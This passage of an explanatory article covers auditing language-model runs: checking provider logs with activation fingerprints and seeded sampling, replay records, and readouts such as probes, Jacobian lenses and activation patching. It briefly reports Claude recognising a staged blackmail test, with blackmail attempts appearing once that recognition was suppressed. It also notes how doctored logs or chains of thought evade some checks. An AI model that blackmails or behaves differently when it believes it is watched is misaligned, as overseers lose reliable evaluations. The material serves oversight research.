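*LLM-42* (2026) proposes to save money by enforcing determinism only for requests that need it, and gives auditing as an example. That suits planned tests, but an investigation into a failure usually concerns a request that nobody marked in advance.

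### Checking a claimed run

Replaying a computation from the log works only if the log is accurate. A provider might have served a cheaper model than it claims, or left a hidden instruction out of the record, and the replay would reconstruct a different computation from the one that produced the answer. Saving all activations would expose this but takes too much space. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that the last-layer activations alone would fill 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

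TOPLOC keeps a short fingerprint of a model's activations. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest entries of a last-layer activation and their positions, packed into 258 bytes. Ong and colleagues chose large entries because rounding errors mostly affect small ones. The verifier recomputes the activation and counts how many of the 128 entries differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size. It accepts up to 38 mismatches. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software produced at most 28, while adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos in every response produced at least 67. Ong and colleagues caution that small changes to a prompt or light retraining of a model are much harder to detect.

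*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly on computers that strangers contributed. TOPLOC checked the work from those computers up to 100 times faster than they had produced it.

Ong and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both point out that a fingerprint of this kind shows that the claimed model would compute these activations when given this text, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could write an answer by hand, run the real model over it and submit a perfect fingerprint. This is a serious gap for someone reconstructing a reasoning path, because a doctored chain of thought would pass the check.

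Karvonen and colleagues close it by checking the random choices too. Many systems sample by adding random noise to each token's score and picking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, the starting number for the random generator, they get the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. Suppose the provider's totals were 5.30 for "Queens" and 5.20 for "New", so it picked "Queens". Because its rounding differs slightly, the verifier gets 5.25 and 5.26, so it would have picked "New". The gap of 0.01 is small enough to be harmless. A token whose total is 3 below that of the verifier's choice is suspicious, and so is a long series of small gaps.

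In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Their token test distinguished the full model from a version with four-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. They also designed a more compact activation fingerprint, which needed only two tokens for the same task. The token test was weaker when they pooled results from different GPU set-ups, and for one mixture-of-experts model it could no longer reliably detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is.

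Cankaya's exact replay would remove the need for tolerances. The provider would store a cryptographic hash of the final activation of a long text. A hash is a short code that changes completely if a single bit of its input changes. Because the final activation depends on the whole computation before it, a matching hash is strong evidence that the replay followed the original run. The verifier can check a random sample of requests rather than all of them. If a provider falsifies 0.1% of its records, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one falsified record.

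All these checks require the provider to commit to the fingerprint or hash before it knows what the auditor will investigate. Otherwise, the provider could alter the log and then compute a matching fingerprint or hash.

### The smallest record for a replay

An auditor who wants to regenerate the full trace needs surprisingly little from the original run.

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Every token in order, including hidden instructions, sampled tokens and tool responses | Together they are the complete input to every pass |
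| The exact weights, in the numerical format that served the request | An updated or more coarsely rounded version computes other activations |
| A list of any cache entries the server dropped, and when | Otherwise the replay can attend to tokens that the original run could not |
| GPU type, software versions and the division of work among GPUs | They determine how the hardware and software round |
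| The batch size at each pass | It can change the order of additions, unless the software prevents this |
| The sampling settings and seed, and a fingerprint handed over at the time | They let the auditor check that the log is genuine |

An auditor who has the tokens, the weights and the list of dropped entries can replay the computation approximately. If the auditor also has the hardware and software details and the batch sizes, the replay is exact, except where the software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

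The part that grows with the length of the run is small. If the log uses 16 bytes per token (four for the token, four for the batch size and eight for a TOPLOC fingerprint), a run of 100,000 tokens takes 1.6 megabytes. CodeLlama's KV cache for a run of that length would be about 30,000 times as large. The weights are far larger than the log, but one copy serves every run of that version. The developer has to keep that copy for as long as someone might want to investigate one of those runs, even after withdrawing the model from service.

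## What can be read from saved activations?

An auditor needs a readout to find the 74 in an activation, whether saved or replayed. A readout is a function that turns the vector into something a person can interpret. One kind is a probe, which the auditor trains to detect a single chosen property. Another is a lens, which uses the model's output layer to turn an activation into a ranking of tokens.

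### Linear probes

A linear probe that predicts a number computes

ŷ = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights with one entry for each entry of h, and b is a constant. A probe that chooses among categories computes one such sum per category, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the activation at the question's last position after layer 20 contains the first atomic number. The auditor runs the model on a few thousand sums of two elements' atomic numbers, saves that activation each time and labels it with the first element's atomic number. The auditor then fits w and b to bring the probe's predictions as close as possible to the labels, and tests the probe on questions that weren't used in the fitting.

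The choice of held-out questions matters because a probe with thousands of weights can memorize the atomic numbers of about a hundred elements. If tungsten appears in both the training and held-out questions, the probe could detect the word "tungsten" in the activation and output 74, the label it learned in training. It would then be right even if the model never retrieved the number. Testing the probe on elements left out of training makes it harder for the probe to succeed this way.

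Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The researcher gives every word a random label, such as 12 for tungsten and 91 for carbon, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model can't have computed them, so the probe can only predict them by memorising them. A score of 90% on the real atomic numbers is poor evidence about the model if the probe also scores 85% on the random ones, and much better evidence if it scores only 20% on them.

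Even a probe that passes these tests may detect a property that the model never uses, because unused results can stay in the residual stream. A probe also finds only what the auditor thought to look for.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the output layer straight away. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer, gives the formula:

LogitLens(hₗ) = W_U norm(hₗ)

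Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output layer, and W_U is the output layer's matrix, with one row per token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every token.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the rows for "74" and "80" are (2, 0) and (0, 2). If we ignore the rescaling, an activation of (3, 1) gives "74" a score of 6 and "80" a score of 2, so the auditor reads 74. This works only if the model represents 74 in the same direction at layer l as at the output. If layer 20 stores 74 in the second dimension and later layers move it to the first, an activation of (0, 3) after layer 20 gives "80" a score of 6 and "74" a score of 0, so the auditor would wrongly read 80.

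Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for such changes with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case it gives the change in each entry of the final activation for a small change in each entry of an earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts, over all positions t, and over the same or later positions t′ where the effect appears:

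Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗ hₗ))

In the two-dimensional example, Jₗ would swap the two entries and turn (0, 3) into (3, 0), so "74" would come first. If Jₗ leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a token ranks highly if the activation makes the model more likely to produce it at some point, even if that token is unlikely to come next.

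An older method, the tuned lens, also has a matrix for each layer, but researchers train the matrices to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early, which makes it a poor tool for finding the intermediate steps.

### Intermediate steps in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly. At the last position, the intermediate values 21 and 42 and the answer 49 were absent from the top of the ranking for about the first third of the layers, then rose together. They separated about 71% of the way through the model. The value 21 reached the top first, followed by 42 about eight percentage points of depth later and 49 in the last layers.

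The lens also shows intermediate steps as words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in word in 70% of cases in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's July 2026 summary, *A global workspace in language models*, points to open-source code for applying the method to other models.

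The lens covers only a small part of what an activation contains. In the middle layers, about 25 token directions are active at a time, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that there are probably fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several tokens may describe one thing. They cite a later analysis that found one or two coherent ideas per layer.

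The small part of the representation that the lens covers seems to matter more than its size suggests. For 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of the unstated step into this part and a much larger remainder. Swapping the covered part changed the answer to match in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder.

An auditor has particular reason to be cautious about numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues tried exchanges with countries, months, animals and number words, they had the least success with number words. They suggest that the model may handle small integers outside the part that the lens covers, or may represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens. The lens also misses concepts without a single-token name, and it gives no clear readings in roughly the first third of the layers. Its output is an unstructured list, so an auditor who sees "spider",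 "legs" and "eight" has to work out how they are related.

In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, the reviewer found the arithmetic result especially convincing. However, the researchers had sampled only some of the layers, so the reviewer noted that the steps may be less sharply separated than they look. The reviewer's main reservation is that the lens identifies variables but not algorithms. It can reveal 21 without showing how the model got there from 4 and 17. The reviewer also expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, because an average over ordinary text is a crude approximation.

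Some independent tests have been less favourable. A commenter on the review used the lens on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect when the model had silently followed a planted hint. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts in the transcript, and the difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens, and the correct answer reached the top ten only at the last layer. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models organise their activations the way Claude does.

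### Computing over dots

The most informative test for auditors so far uses text that contains no written reasoning. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1 to 50, between a question and its answer, and told the models to answer immediately without explanation. Each filler token still gives the model another position at which to compute.

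They studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four tasks:

- adding a recalled fact to a given number, as in "the atomic number of silicon plus 62"
- adding two atomic numbers, including those of tungsten and carbon
- naming a letter of a word the model must first recall, such as the last letter of a capital city
- solving a chain of equations with nonsense variable names

Filler improved accuracy on all of these tasks. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's accuracy on sums of two atomic numbers rose from 27% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 gained only three percentage points on those sums, although filler changed about 9% of its answers from wrong to right. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help.

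The model seems to use the filler as a relay between the question and the answer. Without filler, up to 16% of DeepSeek V3's attention from the answer position went to the question. With 100 dots, that share fell to 3% or 4% at the same layer, and 18% went to the dots, which attended to the question. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the filler on problems that added two atomic numbers. The first number was clearest near the start of the filler, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

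To make these maps, the researchers had to know which numbers to look for. They also built a procedure that doesn't need them:

1. Run the model and save the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to each activation in the second half of the model. From each token's probability, subtract its average at that layer and position across all examples.
3. Add up the remaining scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest tokens.
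4. Give the list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

Subtracting each token's average probability removes tokens that score highly whatever the question. If the full stop has a probability of 0.30 in every example, its score becomes 0. If "74" has a probability of 0.05 in one example and 0.01 on average, its score in that example is 0.04, which ranks it above the full stop.

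The table gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the procedure placed the hidden value among its top two candidates. For sums of two atomic numbers, the procedure had to find both numbers.

| Task and model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact plus a given number, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two atomic numbers, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
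| Two atomic numbers, Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter of a recalled word, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter of a recalled word, Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Chain of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

With the better judge, recovery ranges from 82% to 94%, compared with 35% to 85% without a judge. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the judge reads the numbers from the list or works them out. When Brauer and colleagues gave the judge the list from a different question as a control, it almost never named the right values, so it was not just guessing from the type of task. In another control, they left only numbers in the lists for two atomic numbers, and Sonnet's success on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82% to 36%, about the same as without a judge. The judge had been relying on words in the list, such as the names of elements.

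Brauer and colleagues also kept the words but replaced both atomic numbers with random ones. Sonnet still named the correct pair in 39% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28% for Kimi K2, down from the original 82% and 90%. They emphasise this drop and conclude that the judge selects from numbers in the list. But a judge that sees "tungsten" can supply 74 from its own knowledge of the periodic table, and it must have done something like that in a substantial minority of cases. The same problem arises with an auditor who writes down "74, 6, 80" after reading the question.

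The equations are therefore the best evidence, even though their recovery rate with a judge is among the lowest. Their variable names are meaningless and their numbers random, so the judge can't infer the answer from them and adds almost nothing to the lens's results. DeepSeek V3 had to compute the target, a value in the middle of the chain, and the lens alone ranked it in the top two in 82% of cases.

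The procedure recovers values but not their order, because it adds up the scores over all layers and positions. An auditor who wants the order has to check where each candidate scored highest.

### Where wrong answers go wrong

When the models got a sum of two atomic numbers wrong, both numbers were usually still readable. In DeepSeek V3 with ten dots, both were in the top two for 55% of wrong answers and 34% of correct ones. But the true sum was in the top two for only 2% of wrong answers, compared with 22% of correct ones. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern.

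The true sum is unsurprisingly missing when the model is about to output a different number, but the presence of both atomic numbers suggests that the model recalled the facts and failed to add them. An engineer could not learn this from the wrong answer alone. The readout also depends on the run, unlike a list copied from the question. For capital cities, the hidden name was harder to find when the model answered wrongly, which suggests that it sometimes failed to recall the name.

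### Transplanting the dots

A value in the filler could still be a by-product that the model does not use. To test this, Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching, copying the keys and values at the filler positions from one run (the donor) to the matching positions in another (the recipient). The two questions shared the given number but differed in the fact. For example, the donor's question might be silicon (14) plus 62 and the recipient's oxygen (8) plus 62. If the model uses the filler, the recipient's answer should move from 70 towards 76.

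In 500 pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the recipient's possible next tokens, and the recipient gave that answer in 13% of cases. For the equations, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, but the recipient gave it in only 6% of cases. More often, the transplant produced an answer that belonged to neither run. The filler therefore influences the answer but doesn't fully determine it, perhaps because the recipient can still attend to its own question.

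The transplants also support the lens readings. For sums of two atomic numbers, replacing all 53 filler positions raised the donor's answer by 70 places. Replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was readable raised it by 65, while replacing the other 41 together raised it by 12.

### Without the dots

Models don't usually put filler dots before an answer. When Brauer and colleagues removed the dots, the sum was the clearest value at the answer position in correctly answered questions. The two atomic numbers were only weakly readable there and no longer appeared in separate places. The equations left a better record. At the answer position, the earlier values of the chain were readable in earlier layers and the answer was readable in later ones. But an auditor needs activations from many layers to see that sequence.

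An auditor who has only the activation after the last layer can learn much less. There, the logit lens is identical to the model's output layer, so it gives the probabilities of "80" and the runners-up, which the model computed anyway. The Jacobian lens does not solve this problem. Gurnee and colleagues found that its readings switch to the next token in the last few layers, and Brauer and colleagues, using it on DeepSeek V3, found the hidden numbers at the same layers and positions as with the logit lens.

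A probe isn't limited to what the output layer can express, so it might find traces of the 74 in the final activation. But training the probe requires activations with known labels, and the auditor needs the model to produce them. An auditor who has the model and the prompt can replay the run and read the earlier layers instead.

### Readable but not used

Even with a full trace, the layer where a property is easiest to read may be the wrong place to look for its effect. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations between people with four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, who never stated their level. Just before each reply, they used a probe to identify the partner's level. Its accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80 and fell almost to chance (25%) by layer 40.

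Okamoto and Sarti then took the difference between the activations of two conversations with different levels of expertise and added it to the activations of one. On a scale where 1 means that the whole difference reached the last layer, the effect was 0.01 when they added it at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. So the model was most sensitive to the difference at layers where the probe could barely read it.

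The early information may still have been useful. The study changed activations at only one position, so later layers could probably still pick up the partner's expertise from the unchanged earlier turns. Part of the rise also occurs because a change made close to the last layer has few layers left in which to fade. Still, the study shows that a high probe score at a given layer and position doesn't indicate how much that activation affects the answer.

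Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied a task where the correct method is known. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ( [ { } ] ), where the model has to close the most recently opened bracket first. Probes could read how many brackets were open at each point. On harder versions of the task, the probes' predictions had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true number. But removing the directions the probes relied on did not reduce the model's accuracy.

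The model depended on attention to the matching opening bracket. When Sharma and colleagues blocked it, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with one point when they blocked attention to a random position. Further tests suggested that the number of open brackets helps direct this attention, so the directions may be used even though they aren't necessary. A lens on the residual stream can miss this dependence because it doesn't show where the model attends.

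Gurnee and colleagues found a similar gap in Claude. When the model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was about equally readable from its activations whether it had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

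When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have tracked their length. But the Jacobian lens showed almost no numbers until the researchers asked Claude for the length. An auditor who finds no trace of a value therefore can't conclude that the model didn't use it.

### What a readout can establish

With held-out tests and suitable controls, a readout can show that certain information was present at a given layer and position in a given run. In a staged scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the Jacobian lens returned "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the prompt. That is good evidence that the model had detected the test, but not that the detection changed its behaviour. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, and attempts at blackmail rose from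 none in 180 runs to 13. The reviewer cautions that the removal may work partly by stopping the model from writing those words in its reasoning.

For the tungsten question, the auditor also has to consider that models recall facts they may not need. The reviewer gives the example of a model that reads the name "Michael Jordan" and recalls basketball, Chicago and other associations before it has read the question. Similarly, a model might produce 74 on reading "tungsten" even if the question is about the metal's melting point. The auditor can run such a question as a control. If the 74 shows up just as clearly there, its presence in the original run is no evidence that the model used it in the sum. Even if the 74 appears only when the question calls for a sum, the model could have recalled the total from memory at the same time. The auditor has to change the 74 during a run and see whether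 the answer changes to distinguish these possibilities.

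## What do activation patching and causal tracing show about the route?

An auditor can use activation patching to change the 74 during a run, as Brauer and colleagues did when they copied dots from one run to another. The auditor doesn't have to know how the activation represents the 74, because the test measures how the change affects the answer.

### Three runs

One early form of the method is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to study how models recall facts. Applied to the question about tungsten and carbon, with invented figures, it works like this:

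1. In the clean run, the model processes the original question. The auditor saves every activation and notes the probability of "80", which is 0.80.
2. In the corrupted run, the auditor adds random noise to the embedding of "tungsten", so that the model can no longer tell which element it is. The probability of "80" falls to 0.10.
3. In the restored run, the auditor repeats the corrupted run with the same noise, but overwrites one activation, say the one at "tungsten" after layer 20, with its saved value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual, and the probability of "80" rises to 0.55.

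The indirect effect of that activation is

IE = P(restored) − P(corrupted) = 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45

The noise caused a total drop of 0.70, so restoring this one activation recovers about 64% of the loss. The auditor then repeats the third run for each remaining combination of layer and position to map which activations matter. For a 60-layer model and a 20-token question, that takes 1,200 runs.

The auditor can use a second question instead of adding noise. For example, replacing tungsten with gold (79) changes the answer to 85. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend this approach in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Noise is unreliable because a model can still find the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker than the level Meng and colleagues used. A second question also lets the auditor choose what to vary. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", swapping in the Louvre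 shows where the model handles the landmark, and swapping in an Italian translation shows where it handles the language.

Patching between two prompts can show only how the model handles what differs between them. If both questions ask for a sum, patching can't show how the model recognises that it has to add. To test that, the auditor needs a second question that asks for something else, such as the difference between the two atomic numbers.

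### Restoring and removing

Causal tracing restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. An auditor can also do the reverse and replace a clean activation with a corrupted one in a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that restoring an activation shows whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, while replacing it shows whether it is necessary to keep the answer.

Suppose the model gets 80 by adding 74 and 6, and the auditor corrupts both elements. Restoring the 74 alone doesn't bring back the 80, because the 6 is still missing. But removing either number from a clean run destroys the answer. Now suppose the model adds the numbers but has also memorised the total, and either method alone is enough to produce the 80.

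| How the model gets 80 | Restore one part in a corrupted run | Remove one part from a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both the 74 and the 6 | The answer stays wrong | The answer breaks |
| The addition or the memorised total is enough | The answer returns | The answer stays right |

An auditor would miss both numbers in the first case by only restoring, and both mechanisms in the second by only removing. Real models have backups of this kind, so removing a component that has one makes it look less important than it is.

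Restoring an activation also restores whatever earlier layers contributed to it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring the answer back, so this test identifies the neuron but misses the head, while removing activations identifies both.

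Researchers use path patching to test whether one component feeds another directly. They send the changed activation to only one chosen later component and give all the others the original. An engineer could use it to check whether the head that brings the 74 to the last position passes it directly to the feedforward step that does the addition, or whether something in between transforms the number first.

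### What a patch carries with it

If the auditor copies the layer 20 activation at "gold" into the tungsten run and the answer changes from 80 to 85, the activation affects the answer. But the answer would be 85 whether the activation contains the number 79 or only the information that the element is gold, which a later layer converts into 79. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) similarly warns that in its own experiments, replacing a whole activation can transfer several properties at once, including how far the computation has progressed.

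A narrower patch replaces only one direction within the activation, but this can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such a patch can change the output as expected even though the model doesn't use that direction. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 0 for tungsten and 2 for gold, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for both elements, but later layers would respond if it changed. The auditor suspects that the diagonal direction (1, 1) represents the element and patches only that. The two runs differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the patch changes tungsten's activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The second entry is now 1 instead of the 0 it was in both original runs, and this could push the answer towards 85. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the model represents elements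 along the diagonal.

An auditor can guard against this by comparing several kinds of patch and checking that a patched activation resembles those the model produces without patching. A single successful patch still doesn't establish what the patched part represents.

### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 of those points, with the peak at layer 15. Activations at the end of the prompt also mattered in the last layers, as expected just before the answer.

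The researchers then restored the outputs of feedforward and attention steps separately. At the end of the subject's name, restoring the feedforward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that feedforward steps in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reads its name, and that attention later carries the result to the last position. If the same holds for the tungsten question, the 74 first appears at "tungsten" and then moves to the end of the prompt.

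Later work supports this outline. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used pairs of sentences such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should continue with "linguist". The researchers copied activations from this run into a run on the same text with "actor" in place of "linguist". This shifted the prediction toward "linguist" when they patched the subject in early layers or the last token in late layers.

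The exact layer is much less certain. Meng and colleagues used their results to choose where to edit the model, and developed ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one feedforward step, for example so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris. If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found almost no connection between tracing results and editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

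Hase and colleagues tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. They designed one task to match causal tracing by requiring the edited model to produce the right answer despite noise on the subject. On that task, the tracing results did help predict success, but they explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Their explanation is that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change in the weights can override it. Each layer adds to a running sum, so an edit in one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. Auditors can still use tracing to find where information travelled, but a successful edit is no longer good confirmation of a trace. Nor does an engineer who repairs a fault by editing layer 6 show that the fault arose there.

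More recent studies give further reasons for caution. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings:

| Wording | Layer found |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

They found a similar shift for the Space Needle. These few examples come from a demonstration of a software tool, so they don't show how often the layer changes. But they suggest that an auditor should trace the exact prompt under investigation rather than rely on results from a differently worded one.

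*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. In one, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest causal tracing results were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33. Two other methods of finding important layers agreed closely with causal tracing in both models, so a faulty trace is unlikely to explain the difference.

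### Questions with a hidden step

Tracing is more relevant to reasoning when the model has to combine facts. The question "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires two steps, or hops, from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such questions in six Llama and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They left out questions that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer", because these might not require the bridge entity.

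The researchers read each activation by inserting it into a different prompt and letting the model continue the text, a technique called Patchscopes. When a model answered correctly, they could read the bridge entity at the end of a phrase such as "the performer of Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last position between layers 13 and 14. This fits the expected route, with the first hop in the early layers and the second in later ones.

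When Llama 3 8B answered incorrectly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 12 instead of layer 9. Biran and colleagues suspected that by then the model had passed the layers with the knowledge it needed for the second hop. They tested this with back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one at the same token position, then reruns the model from there. This creates a route from later layers back to earlier ones, which an ordinary transformer lacks.

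Depending on the model and position, back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong. The model knew both facts separately in all of these cases, so the result is evidence that it sometimes fails because it runs out of suitable layers. However, the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which pair to use. The figures therefore measure how many failures at least one pair can repair, not how many an auditor could diagnose or fix with a pair chosen in advance.

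Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, agree only partly with this explanation. They asked Llama 2 7B questions such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. Across 568 questions about people, the model gave the right answer 52.3% of the time and the bridge entity (here, Mozart's mother Maria) 42.4% of the time. In the failures, the last position drew heavily on late-layer information from the word "mother", which supported Leopold somewhat but Maria more. So the later layers may contain the required knowledge and still produce the wrong answer, because they support the bridge entity more strongly.

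In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that models generally work through such questions one hop at a time. They used questions with up to four hops and recorded the earliest layer at which Patchscopes could read each entity. The table shows the average layers for Llama 3 8B on questions it answered correctly.

| Number of hops | First bridge entity, read at the subject | Final answer, read at the last position |
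|---|---|---|
| 2 | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 |
| 3 | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 |
| 4 | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 |

With two hops, the bridge entity is readable before the final answer, as Biran and colleagues found, but with four hops, the final answer is readable before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once, including candidate answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them.

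The early answer may not have much influence, however. Liu and colleagues also put corrupted activations into clean runs. In GPT-J, the weaker of their two models, corrupting early layers near the end of the prompt did more damage than corrupting them at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, it did much less damage than corrupting them at the subject. Llama may therefore still rely mainly on what it computes at the subject, even though the final answer is readable very early. An auditor who lists entities by the layer where each first appears learns the order in which they became readable. To find the order in which the model used them, the auditor would need to patch activations at several layers.

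### Changing the state but not the history

A model that follows a sequence of events can answer a question about the current state either by looking back at the text and working out the answer, or by using a summary of that state it built along the way. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, distinguished between these methods by changing the summary while keeping the text the same.

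They told Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, where three to five objects were and then described two swaps. Suppose red starts at A, blue at B and green at C:

| | First swap | Second swap | Final locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient run | A and B | B and C | Red at C, blue at A, green at B |
| Donor run | A and C | B and C | Red at B, blue at C, green at A |

The sentence about the second swap is the same in both runs. Dai and Fan copied the donor's activations at this sentence's tokens, from layer 8 upwards, into the recipient run. They restored the recipient's own activations at all earlier positions, so its record of the first swap was intact. They then asked the model where the objects were and told it to answer immediately.

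The patch moved the model's answers towards the donor's locations, although it should have made no difference if the model had worked out the answer from the text. The model gave the donor's location in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the number of objects and the type of donor. In a sham version, which wrote the recipient's own activations back, it did so in 13% to 39%, because it sometimes makes that mistake anyway. Compared with the sham, the real patch raised the share from 16% to 56% with three objects and a donor that had a different first swap, but only from 39% to 47% with four objects and a donor that skipped the first swap.

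In all 48 histories of every version, the model correctly reported which locations the first swap had named. So it could describe past events correctly and still answer questions about the present from a state that did not match those events. An auditor who questions a model about earlier events can learn whether it has access to the text, but not whether it used the text to reach its conclusion.

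Dai and Fan found a flaw in their first design only by asking the model about the swap. In that design, the donor differed in the last swap, and they replaced the activations at that sentence. All 144 answers about the affected objects changed to the donor's locations, as intended. But when they asked what the last swap had been, the model named the donor's swap in all 48 histories. The patch had replaced the model's record of the event as well as its summary of the state, so they discarded the design.

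The same kind of patch worked for counting. The researchers gave a model a list of identical items, replaced the activations of the last eight to twelve items with activations from a donor list of a different length, and then added more items. For example, the original list might have 20 items and the donor list 30, with five more items added. A model that continues from the copied state should then answer 35, and one that recounts the text should answer 25. The answer exactly matched the count expected from the copied state in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b.

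These experiments also show that an intervention's effect depends on where researchers make it. In six models, Dai and Fan could read the count from the activation at the last position of the prompt. But when they changed that activation's value along the direction they had used to read the count, the answer almost always stayed the same. Shifting the count in the middle layers, at the positions of the items, changed the answer in three of the models.

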